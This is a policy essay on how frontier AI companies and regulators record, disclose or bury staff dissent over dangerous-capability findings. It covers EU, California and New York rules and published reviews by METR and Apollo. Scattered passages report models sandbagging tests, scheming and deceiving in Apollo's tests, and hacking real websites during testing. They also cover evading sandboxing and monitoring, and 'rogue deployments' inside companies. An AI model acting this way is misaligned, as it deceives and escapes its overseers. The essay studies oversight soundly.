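OpenAI writes there that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold, even without direct evidence, because it could not rule this out. This practice could help a dissenter more than any record. If OpenAI applied it consistently, a serious unresolved doubt would change the finding itself. The tester would still have to persuade the Safety Advisory Group that her 30% means the threshold can't be ruled out.

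| | Anthropic, for risk reports | OpenAI, for releases |
|---|---|---|
| Where a tester can write down her dissent | Internal feedback on the draft | Observations in the Capabilities Report |
| Who receives it | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, then the board and the Trust | Safety Advisory Group |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, and sometimes also the board and the Trust | OpenAI's leadership, after a recommendation from the group |
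| What other staff can see | Full report for at least 200 people, minimally redacted report for others with ordinary clearance | Summary of the results and recommendation, on request |
| What the company must record | It must ask for feedback and forward it | It must document the decision and reasoning |
| Explicit duty to record each dissent | None | None in its rules on internal transparency |
| Duty to publish dissent | None | None in its rules on public disclosure |

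Google DeepMind gives less detail about its procedure. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework allows the general release of a model that has reached a threshold only after a corporate governance body accepts the safety case, a structured argument that the release is safe enough. The framework does not specify how that body should handle dissent.

Anthropic's rules are the best of these for a dissenter, because they carry staff criticism all the way to the board.

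### How a single voice absorbs disagreement

Even if the executives read every objection, the public will usually read only one opinion, because the company publishes the assessment as its sole author. Suppose six assessors put the chance that a model has crossed a threshold at 2%, 3%, 5%, 5%, 10% and 45%. All six could honestly accept the sentence "We think it is unlikely that the model has crossed the threshold." So could six assessors who all said 12%, which is about the average of the first group's estimates. Somebody ought to find out what the person at 45% has seen, but readers have no reason to ask, because the sentence doesn't show that anyone gave a much higher estimate.

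Drafters have good reasons to settle on agreed wording. Executives need a finding they can act on, and a report with six authors arguing in every paragraph would be very hard to use. Making the claims consistent also improves the text. Readers lose something important only when the agreed wording hides a disagreement that would have changed how much they trusted the finding.

More careful wording helps only partly. In the August report, Anthropic concluded that its models were "very unlikely" to have a hidden form of severe misalignment that affects their behaviour across many situations. It gave four arguments for this. Experience with earlier models and Anthropic's own alignment tests each made such misalignment "unlikely". Experiments with deliberately flawed training and the particular training these models had received each made it "somewhat unlikely".

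These grades show readers where Anthropic considers its case weaker. Four moderately strong arguments can together make a very strong case, but only if they don't all fail for the same reason. A tester might accept each argument and still doubt the combined case, perhaps because she thinks a model that can recognise tests would undermine several of them at once. If the drafters disagree with her, the grades can stay the same, and the published list won't show the disagreement.

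OpenAI uses a phrase that can hide disagreement in a similar way. In both of its frameworks, OpenAI says that test results inform its decision on whether a model has reached a threshold, but that the decision also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Some judgment is unavoidable when no test can settle the question. It can even help a tester, because the group may consider transcripts and impressions that a strict rule about scores would exclude.

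A holistic judgment is hard to prove wrong. If a tester objects, the decision makers can truthfully reply that they considered her transcripts and gave them little weight. Two people could agree about every piece of evidence and still reach opposite findings because they weigh it differently. The published explanation may then list the evidence correctly without revealing that another weighting would have reversed the result.

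OpenAI has promised to record the conditions under which its justification would fail, and doing so could reduce this problem. For instance, the company could write that it would have reached a different finding if it had trusted the expert testers more than the automated tests. A dissenter could then see exactly where she disagreed with the group.

### The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team

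Somebody also has to combine the findings about different dangers. OpenAI has denied a report that it disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. That team ran the one-week tests of GPT-4o in 2024.

OpenAI's frameworks don't settle the dispute. In May, the company still listed separate heads of preparedness and safety systems, but that doesn't show what happened two months later. A company can also move a team's members elsewhere and keep running its tests, so an outsider who says the team is gone and a spokesperson who says the work continues might be describing the same change.

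If a company split risk assessment among specialist teams, with biologists assessing biological risks and security experts assessing hacking, each danger might get better attention. A tester could also take a doubt to someone who understands it, without waiting for a central team that has ten other models to assess.

Small doubts add up across teams. Suppose three teams each rule out a different dangerous capability, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 27% chance that at least one team is wrong. Each team can accurately report that its own finding is probably right, but nobody will record the 27% chance unless someone is responsible for the overall assessment.

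The mistakes may also have a common cause. If a model deliberately underperforms on tests, it could mislead all three teams, each of which might treat a slightly odd result as a local problem. Some dangers also make others harder to control. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI warns that a model with strong hacking abilities and long-range autonomy might get around sandboxing and monitoring, which would weaken the company's ability to track and limit every other risk. A security team could notice the hacking ability, and another team the autonomy, without either seeing how serious the combination is.

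The Safety Advisory Group could still provide the overall view, since it receives the reports on all the tracked dangers. But it would depend on the teams to mention their doubts, because its members may not have read the transcripts. This is an argument about what a split would probably do, and isn't evidence that OpenAI has made one.

### Lawsuits and written doubts

A written doubt can also become evidence against the company. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. The subpoenas reportedly sought documents about safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. That same month, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, as Tech Policy Press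 reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*.

Those suits mostly concern harm to ChatGPT's users, not findings that a model lacks catastrophic capabilities. But in any case of this kind, a memo in which a tester objects to the official finding could help the plaintiffs show that the company knew about a danger it did not mention.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic found in a retrospective review that models under test had had unintended access to the internet and had hacked real websites in three incidents. In a follow-up letter, which was not a subpoena, the Office of Rep. Casar asked Anthropic whether anyone had noticed anomalous activity in the test environments before July 23, whether the company had collected network logs, and "who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them". The office complained that Anthropic had not answered the first question when lawmakers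 asked it in August.

An employee who follows this news might raise her next doubt in conversation rather than in writing. A manager might encourage her to, or a lawyer might suggest milder wording. These possibilities are inferred from the incentives. The subpoenas, the suits and the letter are on record, but they don't show that any tester has avoided writing down a doubt because of them.

A company could also send sensitive objections through its lawyers, because US law often protects communications made to obtain legal advice. The objections would still be written down, but fewer colleagues would probably read them. OpenAI's legal department oversees updates to the Frontier Governance Framework, and the company describes "ongoing legal and compliance reviews" of its risk management. This does not show that lawyers edit the findings about particular models.

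The law also gives companies a reason to publish doubts, because most of the legal danger comes from the difference between the private record and the public statement. Suppose the tester writes down her 30% estimate, the company states publicly, without qualification, that it has ruled the capability out, and the model later causes serious harm. Her memo would then be very damaging. If the company had instead published that most assessors ruled the capability out but one put the chance at 30%, the memo would only confirm what readers already knew.

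A company can close the gap between the doubts its staff record and those it publishes by publishing the doubts or by making sure that nobody writes them down. The second option is easier in the short run and avoids an awkward headline on the day of the release, but it leaves the company without evidence that it took the objections seriously and had reasonable answers. Anthropic has made this option harder by promising to ask for criticism and send it to the chief executive and the board. The same promise might make some staff more cautious about what they write, because the executives could not later claim that they had never seen it.

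Some evidence suggests that legal pressure has not stopped Anthropic from admitting problems. The FTC began its investigation in the summer of 2026, the same summer the August risk report came out. Mowshowitz, who had at first been sceptical of such reports, wrote that Anthropic had revealed a lot of new information it did not have to disclose, some of it alarming. He added that this assumes Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst. His examples are mostly mistakes in training and monitoring, which a company can admit without revealing that its staff disagreed about a finding.

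Keeping a doubt out of writing doesn't fully protect a company either. Later in October, Axios reported that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Investigators can ask a witness what colleagues said in a meeting, and if nobody took notes, the company will have no record of how it responded to the doubt.

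## What regulators are sent

Anthropic and OpenAI executives can overrule a dissent without telling the public. None of the three main sets of rules for advanced AI explicitly requires companies to tell regulators about disagreement among their staff. The European Union's code of practice comes closest, because companies that follow it must hand over much of the evidence a dissenter would rely on. California and New York mostly require summaries.

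### The European Union's Model Report

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models could cause large-scale harm, which the Act calls systemic risk. These duties began on August 2, 2025, and the Act lets the European Commission enforce them from August 2, 2026. Companies can use a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. The Commission says the code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

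The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out what these companies must send to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. The main document is the Model Report, normally due by the time a model goes on the market. Companies may redact it only where national security law requires them to.

| What the Code requires | Must staff disagreement appear? |
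|---|---|
| An estimate of how likely and how severe each risk is, in numbers or in words such as "moderate" | No, one official estimate is enough |
| A safety margin that allows for uncertainty in the assessment | No, though disagreement is a reason for a wider margin |
| A detailed justification for going ahead, and the conditions under which it would no longer hold | No, but a doubt may appear as one of the conditions |
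| The results of the risk analysis and "any information relevant to understanding them" | Arguably, if it changes how someone should read the results |
| All relevant test results, with at least five random samples from each test | No, but the evidence behind a doubt often must |
| Available reports from outside evaluators | Yes for the evaluators' disagreement, no for employees' |
| Records of key decisions, if the AI Office asks | Only if the company treated the disagreement as part of the decision |

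The phrase "any information relevant to understanding them" is the best argument for including a dissent. It might apply to a survey like Anthropic's about Opus 4.6. An official can't properly understand a count of 0 of 16 without knowing that five people first gave a more worrying answer, so a company that relied on such a survey should arguably report the first answers as well. The company could reply that those answers were mistakes and the corrected count is the result, and the Code doesn't settle which view is right.

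Its explicit rule on uncertainty is narrower and requires companies to explain their uncertainties about how people will use the model and build it into other systems. Uncertainty about what the model can do is covered mainly by the safety margin, which must account for the possibility that testers failed to draw out the model's full abilities, or that similar assessments were wrong in the past.

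The Code does much more to ensure that regulators see outside evaluators' doubts than employees' doubts. Companies must generally use outside evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or a proper search finds nobody qualified. The company must attach any available reports from these evaluators, within the limits of confidentiality, and explain whether and how their input affected its decision. The AI Office should therefore see an outside evaluator's report that the tests were too weak to support a rule-out, but an employee who writes the same thing in an internal memo has no right to have it passed on.

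A complaint about lack of time is more likely to show up. Companies must describe the resources they gave their own testers, and the Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. If a company squeezed its testing into a week, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in 2024, an official could spot the problem without hearing from anyone on the team.

Companies must also promote a "healthy risk culture". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists internal challenges to decisions as one part of this. Another example in the Code is an anonymous survey which finds that staff are comfortable raising concerns. But such a survey measures whether staff would speak up, not whether they agree with the company's findings. A company could report that 95% of its staff feel comfortable raising concerns while 40% of its evaluators think the latest rule-out is wrong. The survey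 is also only an example, so a company can choose not to run one.

The public sees less than the AI Office, because companies only have to publish a summary of the Model Report, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

### California's summaries

California's governor signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main reporting duties apply to developers with annual revenues above $500 million. A capable model trained with less computing power is not subject to these duties.

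The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. The report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, through a single incident of a specified kind, such as a cyberattack carried out without meaningful human oversight. A system card can serve as the transparency report. A company may mention that its evaluators disagreed, but it only has to summarise the official finding.

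A separate duty covers models that companies use internally, where many of the doubts that Axios reported in November 2026 arose. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law doesn't require the assessment itself. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests, so a dissenting employee may be unable to find out whether her company's summary mentioned her objection.

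SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

Another provision could matter more for dissent, because it requires a large developer to follow the safety framework it publishes under the law and lets the attorney general seek a penalty if it doesn't. If a developer promised in its framework to send every written dissent to the board, failing to send one would be a violation. But the risk of a penalty gives developers a reason to leave such promises out or put them in a separate policy.

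### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025 and an amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the original text with one that closely follows California's law. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, so companies did not have to file anything under it in December 2026.

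Large developers will have to publish the same kinds of summaries and send quarterly summaries of risk from internal use to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The ban on misleading statements has the same exception. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

In New York, as in California, companies may report staff disagreement but don't have to. New York's new office can change this more easily because the Act lets it consider additional reporting requirements that would promote safety and transparency. For example, it could require each company to state how many of its assessors disagreed with a rule-out.

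In May 2026, Senator Gounardes introduced the New York State Senate's *S10456* (2026), which would have the office set minimum standards for safety frameworks. Another of the senator's bills in the State Senate provides for outside verifiers to check whether companies follow their frameworks. A verifier could confirm that a company ran every promised test without asking whether the testers believed the conclusion.

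### Reports from individual employees

If the filing leaves out an employee's doubt, she can sometimes report it herself. SB 53 gives special protection to "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This should cover most people who test for dangerous capabilities, but it may not cover contractors or outside testers. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations.

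A covered employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. She needs "reasonable cause to believe", not proof, that her information reveals either a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The special protection doesn't cover telling a journalist.

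If the company punishes her and she sues, she has to show that her report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons anyway.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, which employees can use if they have a good-faith belief in what they report. The developer must update the employee monthly on the investigation and share the reports and responses every quarter with its officers and directors, except those the employee has accused. Despite its title, *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) calls the secure channel and the protection of internal reports a step forward.

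The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. The directive protects contractors and former employees as well as current ones, provided they have reasonable grounds to believe their information is true. They can report internally or to the authorities, and can go public in limited circumstances. An employee who thinks a lawful judgment is overconfident may have no breach to report. The Code's risk-culture measure is broader, because one of its examples is not retaliating against people who give the authorities well-founded information about systemic risks, whether or not anyone broke a rule.

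The amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. Employees in New York can use section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which protects them if they tell a supervisor or a public body about something they reasonably believe is illegal or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

None of these laws requires anyone to attach an employee's report to the company's filing. In California, an employee can report to the attorney general, while the company sends its summary of internal risk to the Office of Emergency Services. The attorney general may pass the employee's report to other state agencies but doesn't have to. An official could therefore read a reassuring summary without knowing that another office had received an objection to it.

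### A 20% doubt and a filed rule-out

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has crossed a threshold for helping to make biological weapons. Her colleagues put the chance at 2%. The executives read her memo, side with her colleagues and file a report ruling out that the model has crossed the threshold.

Under the EU Code, the company can give its own estimate and describe the risk as "unlikely" without mentioning her 20% estimate. It must still submit the relevant test results and any transcripts that materially affect how someone should understand the risk. An official might therefore receive the transcripts that worried her without learning that they worried anyone. The company would also have to justify its safety margin, which would be easy if it could explain why she was wrong, but much harder if it had simply preferred the lower estimate.

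In California, the outcome would depend largely on the company's wording. "We think the model has probably not crossed the threshold" would be accurate even by her estimate. "We have ruled this out" is more doubtful, but the company could argue that it considered her evidence and came to a reasonable conclusion in good faith. "None of our evaluators saw a serious chance of this" would be false, and executives who had read her memo could hardly claim good faith.

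This exception may discourage companies from asking staff for dissent, since executives who never saw any could more easily say they acted in good faith. But they must also show that the statement was reasonable, and a prosecutor could argue that it is unreasonable to publish a statement ruling out a risk without asking the people who ran the tests.

California is less certain to protect her if she goes to the attorney general. Suppose she thinks a model that has crossed the threshold would have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. Since she puts the chance that this model has crossed it at 20%, the overall risk is 0.2%, or one in 500. Many would call that a substantial danger for an event that could kill more than 50 people, but the law does not specify a probability. Her case for protection would be stronger if she could show that the company had misdescribed its tests or skipped a step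 in its framework. The internal channel is easier to use, because she only has to believe in good faith that the danger is specific and substantial.

For assessments published from January 2027, New York would treat a claim that a risk has been ruled out much as California would, but with a higher penalty for repeat violations. An employee's protection there would come from general labour law.

### The White House accord

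On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord's commitments as voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though President Trump called it morally binding.

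The companies agreed to four layers of oversight. Internal controls will monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, and an internal team will check that these controls work. An independent external auditor or evaluator will also assess the controls. An independent board committee will receive reports from all of these people and make sure the company fixes the problems they find.

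The accord originally had no deadlines. After a meeting with the administration's AI task force in early December, the companies agreed to the following dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

- **By December 31, 2026:** form the internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timeline for technical safety controls.
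- **By January 31, 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee.

The auditors have no deadline, and it is unclear whether they will see internal dissent. Their task is to assess whether the controls work, and Mascellino's account of the accord does not mention staff disagreement. One auditor could reasonably want to read the evaluators' objections, since a company that ignores its own testers may not be monitoring its models well. Another might check only that the tests ran on schedule and that someone signed the results.

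An auditor could find the 20% memo if the contract gave them the right to read draft assessments and interview staff privately, but probably would not if they worked only from documents the company selected. Even an auditor who found it would report to the board committee under the accord, and Mascellino mentions no duty to tell the government or the public.

The accord gives a dissenter more people to approach, including the internal team. If she tells the team that the company's tests fail to detect a dangerous ability, she is reporting a fault in the controls, which the team is supposed to look for. A doubt about how executives weighed the evidence fits that role less well.

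### The rules in practice

Outsiders can see very little of how these rules work, because regulators receive the EU's Model Reports and California's internal-use summaries in confidence. There is no well-known case of a regulator in either place penalising a company for leaving out staff disagreement. The Federal Trade Commission's investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI relies on older consumer protection powers.

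System cards are the most visible documents that can satisfy SB 53, and the law leaves much of the choice of detail to companies. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6, published five weeks after the law took effect, gave both the original split in its staff survey and the final count. The law requires only summaries of the assessment and its results, so a card with the final count alone would probably have complied, provided it wasn't materially misleading.

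The first official figures on employee reports should come in 2027. From January 1 of that year, California's attorney general must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. These figures could show whether employees are using the new protection, but not how many doubts companies left out of their filings, because many employees with doubts will never write to the attorney general.

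### Would compulsory disclosure make staff less candid?

A legislature could get staff doubts to regulators by requiring companies to file every written dissent. The main argument against this is that people speak more freely in private. An evaluator might tell a colleague that a result "smells wrong" but hesitate if the remark would go to a government office under her name. Managers might also stop asking for written comments. US courts accept a similar argument when they let federal agencies withhold some of their internal deliberations.

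Suppose ten evaluators have doubts, and eight of them would tell the executives if their comments stayed internal. If compulsory disclosure reduced this to five, the executives would hear three fewer doubts and the regulator five more. That could be a bad trade if executives usually act on the doubts they hear, and a good one if they usually don't. Nobody has published the figures needed to tell which is the case at any AI company.

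The rule could let a company file each assessor's estimate and reasons without names, and the regulator could keep them confidential. If everyone had to give an estimate, nobody would have to volunteer as the dissenter. The regulator would see the evaluator's 20% beside her colleagues' 2%, and could tell if anyone hadn't answered.

Anonymity would protect her less in a small team, where everyone may know who wrote 20%. In the interviews by Milliken and her colleagues, employees most often kept quiet for fear of being seen as troublemakers. If evaluators feel the same way, a manager who reads their estimates before filing may discourage them more than the regulator who reads the estimates afterwards. Sending estimates directly to the regulator would avoid this, but executives would have to decide on the release without seeing them.

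## Reviews published beside the company's own finding

A minority report is a written dissent that is kept or published with the official finding. AI companies don't normally publish these, but Anthropic has come close several times since 2025 by letting critics review its risk reports and publishing some of their reviews.

### The pilot report of 2025

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the company's first attempt at such a report, put the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 at very low but not negligible. Two reviews came out with it, an internal one by Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger for the company's Alignment Stress-Testing team and an external one by METR. Both accepted the stated level of risk.

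The internal team had all the information the report's writers had. It checked their facts and redid some of their analysis. Bowman (2025), the report's lead writer, said in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the team disagreed with some of the "framings".

METR mainly disputed how much the tests could show. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, so testers would probably have seen signs of any harmful goals. METR mostly accepted this for complicated plans, but thought the model might have learned in training to behave well in tests by a kind of instinct, without writing down a reason. In that case, the tests were weaker evidence than Anthropic claimed. METR became slightly less confident in the overall finding, but still thought this kind of hidden misalignment was unlikely, given experience with earlier models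 and Opus 4's limited abilities.

METR also wanted Anthropic to state which evidence was critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if that evidence turned out to be wrong. A tester who distrusts one experiment could then see whether the conclusion would change if she were right, or would only lose some of its supporting evidence.

Anthropic answered many of the criticisms by changing the report. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version lists 3 and 9, some of them new. Most of these changes were probably corrections, but METR did not publish the earlier version, so outsiders can't see everything that was wrong with the draft.

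One of the errors, about training pressure on the model's written reasoning, is public. METR's questions exposed it, and Anthropic (2025) attributed it to "internal miscommunications". A review can therefore reveal that staff disagree about the facts without knowing it.

Anthropic left other disagreements unresolved. Bowman and colleagues wrote that they did not endorse every concern in the reviews and that more time and discussion could have settled some of them, but they chose to publish anyway. This was a good decision, because a company that waits for consensus gives its critics a reason to drop their objections so that the document can come out.

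However, a harsh review in the pilot would not have delayed a release, though it would have been embarrassing. Opus 4 had been on sale since May, and Anthropic had already determined that it was below the threshold at which the company's policy would have required such a report. The pilot is therefore weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do with a critical review that arrived the week before a launch.

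### Internal reviews since the pilot

Anthropic's staff have also reviewed later reports, but these reviews do not seem to be public. METR received a draft of the Stress-Testing team's review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report. It later examined the February 2026 risk report, and the non-public material it received included an internal review of that report.

Even in 2025, Anthropic published only part of what the Stress-Testing team wrote. The team also wrote a report on the evidence that Opus 4 had not crossed the autonomy threshold. Anthropic gave that report to METR but left it out of the public release. Of all these documents, it comes closest to a staff review of a finding that a model has not crossed a threshold.

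METR lists the unpublished reviews among its sources but does not summarise their arguments, so the public does not know whether they were critical. An employee's objection can therefore reach an outside expert who has signed a nondisclosure agreement and still not be published.

Anthropic may have good reasons for withholding these reviews. An internal critique might describe gaps in monitoring that an attacker could use, and reviewers may write more frankly if they know only colleagues will read their work. But in 2025 the company solved the first problem by giving METR a redacted version of the team's review alongside the full one, and it could do so again.

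### How METR reviewed the February 2026 report

METR's review of the section on automated research took about two months:

- **March 6:** Anthropic gave a small team at METR a non-public document with some of the evidence behind the report. The team could discuss it with Anthropic staff in a shared Slack channel.
- **March 25:** METR sent Anthropic a draft list of disagreements.
- **April 14:** METR sent a draft of the review.
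- **April 27:** METR sent two finished versions.
- **May 8:** METR published both.

The document contained the internal review, the staff survey questions, details of the follow-up with participants, and some results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs that AI research was speeding up. METR also used what it had learned from its earlier review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, for which Anthropic had shown it five redacted passages and answered more than two dozen questions.

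Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any redactions in the February report. METR noted that the report relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. A report can have few redactions because the sensitive evidence was never included.

The original version of METR's review covers the report as it stood on April 27. In the updated version, METR assumes that Anthropic will make certain corrections, and so drops one significant issue and one minor one, both about how Anthropic described the staff survey. Its favourable rating of the report's information in that version depends on a correction that Anthropic had not yet made.

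Publishing two versions is still better than publishing one. Readers can see what METR found and which criticisms Anthropic was expected to act on, which they couldn't do with the pilot. METR (2026) had done the same in March for the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, publishing one review of the February 11 text and another of a revision it received on March 3.

Because of the nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic checked the reviews before publication. It could remove sensitive information, and METR could tell readers if it did, but Anthropic removed nothing. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, which METR said was because the process was still a pilot.

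This veto was weaker than it sounds, because METR could say publicly at any point that it was reviewing the report, and people would have asked why if no review had appeared. Even an unused veto can affect a review, since a reviewer might soften a criticism to get the review published. There is no evidence that METR did this, and it was willing to call Anthropic's evidence inadequate. METR wants to limit Anthropic's control to redactions, but Anthropic still had a veto in October 2026, when METR reviewed part of the August report.

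### Agreeing with a conclusion but not with the case for it

METR rated Anthropic's main claims for the rigour of the reasoning and the adequacy of the information, and stated separately whether it agreed:

| Claim, shortened | Rigour | Information | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |
| This is enough to consider the risk from automated research low for now | Significant issues | Not rated | Uncertain |
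| The risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |
| The risk would also be very low if all developers had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not rated | Yes |
| Anthropic will need more comprehensive reports if it becomes less confident about this | Sufficient | Not rated | Yes |

METR agreed with the first and third claims but was uncertain about the second, which is supposed to connect them. It reached Anthropic's conclusion on different grounds, mainly its own tests and the model's record in public use.

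Suppose a reviewer will call the risk "very low" only if the chance that a model has a dangerous ability is below 2%. She starts with an estimate of 20%. The company's report contains a survey whose result is three times as likely if the model lacks the ability as if it has it, which lowers her estimate to about 8%. Based on the report alone, she would disagree with the company. But she also has her own test results and evidence from three months of public use, which together are ten times as likely if the model lacks the ability. These lower her estimate to below 1%, so she agrees.

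Her agreement does not show that the company was justified when it made the decision. The people who approved the release did not have the three months of public use that later helped persuade her, so their case was weaker. A tester who objected in February that the evidence was too weak could have been right, even though the model turned out to be as limited as the tester's colleagues thought.

METR calls an issue "critical" only if it is severe enough to make METR significantly disagree with the key conclusion of Anthropic's report, and it found no such issues. But METR also wrote that without evidence from outside the report, it would have asked for much more information, and would have classed some issues as critical if Anthropic had not supplied enough. Someone who sees only that METR found no critical issues will therefore probably think better of the report than METR did.

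### Apollo's advice on an early Claude Opus 4

Anthropic had published a blunter outside opinion in May 2025, in the system card for Claude Opus 4. Apollo Research had tested an early version of the model and found that it schemed and deceived very often when doing so would help it reach its goal. Apollo advised against deploying that version, even inside the company.

Anthropic answered that it had largely fixed the problem before release. In the pilot report, it described the earliest versions of Opus 4 as frequently incoherent and prone to playing characters with undesirable goals, and the final model as much more stable. Apollo's advice covered only the early version, so readers had to rely on Anthropic's own tests to judge whether the final one was better.

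Anthropic never sold the version that Apollo objected to, so it could publish Apollo's advice and agree with it. A company would find it much harder to publish advice against a model it was launching, and there is no well-known case of one doing so.

### Outside criticism of OpenAI and Google

OpenAI did something similar in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download and modify. It had asked METR and other outside experts to review its method for testing whether someone could retrain the models to be dangerous. In the model card, OpenAI listed the recommendations it had adopted and some it had not, with its reasons. Readers could therefore see some of the advice OpenAI had not followed, but only in OpenAI's words.

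There is no well-known case of Google publishing a critical review beside one of its own findings. Google DeepMind did take part, along with OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, in a project that led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on the risks from AI that companies use internally. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, METR concluded that AI models now have the means, motive and opportunity to start "minimal rogue deployments", in which an AI system runs inside a company without the company's permission.

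The four companies had no right to approve this publication, and METR called that a meaningful improvement. They may have found this easier to accept because the report covered the industry as a whole. That scope also makes it less useful as a minority report. It was not published beside any one company's assessment, so readers have to work out which published findings it contradicts, if any.

METR's report also includes results from an exercise at Anthropic, in which a tester imagined he was an evil version of Claude and looked for ways to start a rogue deployment without getting caught. An Anthropic employee initiated the collaboration. METR does not say that this employee doubted the company's monitoring, but an employee who did could use the same approach, and would not have to win an argument with colleagues if an outsider could show that the monitoring fails.

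### Anthropic's rules for external review

Under its current framework, Anthropic must obtain an external review of a risk report only if it has concluded that a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research and has redacted the public version so heavily that readers can't meaningfully judge that conclusion.

The first condition is a problem for anyone who doubts a rule-out, because if Anthropic wrongly decides that a model is below the threshold, it does not have to let an outsider check. Anthropic has not yet announced that any model has crossed the threshold, so the METR reviews of 2026 went beyond what this rule requires.

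The Long-Term Benefit Trust can close this gap by requesting a review of all or part of any risk report. It has had this power since April 2026 but did not use it for the August report. Such a review may be private, though.

Anthropic has set fairly strict rules on who can do a formal review:

- **Expertise:** Reviewers need significant experience with tests for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and should know how such tests can mislead.
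- **Independence:** They should have reasons to be candid. Anthropic's example of an unsuitable reviewer is a team whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on continued work with Anthropic and similar companies.
- **Conflicts of interest:** The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. Neither can the individual reviewers or anyone above them in their organisation, and none of these people can be a relative, partner or housemate of anyone at Anthropic.
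- **Approval:** Anthropic consults its board, and the Trust has to approve the choice.

The last rule is probably the most useful, because it stops executives from choosing a friendly reviewer on their own. The rule on personal relationships does not mention friendship or past employment, which could matter in a field where many experts have worked together. A stricter rule might leave very few qualified reviewers.

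Formal reviewers would have more freedom than METR had in the spring. Anthropic promises not to restrict what they publish, except to protect confidential information, even if they raise concerns about the company's conduct during the review. If Anthropic refused to let a reviewer speak to a tester, for example, the reviewer could say so. Reviewers must also state whether any redaction matters to their disagreements with the report, so the public would know when a dispute depends on evidence it cannot see.

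Anthropic will show formal reviewers nearly everything in the report, removing only what it must to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. But it does not promise to show them the internal feedback on the draft. METR received internal reviews because Anthropic chose to share them. A future reviewer could read a whole report without learning that half the staff who commented on it had objected.

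Since July, Anthropic has also said explicitly that different organisations can review different sections. This makes sense because few groups know enough about both biology and AI research. But some arguments span more than one section. In the February report, Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for automation in other sciences. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it, and did not investigate deeply because it lacked expertise in fields such as biological weapons. If each reviewer stays within one specialty, a claim like this may go unchecked.

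### Limited access and late reviews

All of these reviews depended on access that the companies gave voluntarily. METR can ask for a document or an interview, but it can't demand one, and a company that disliked a review could decline to commission another. (The auditors promised under the White House accord may have firmer rights, but the terms are still unclear.)

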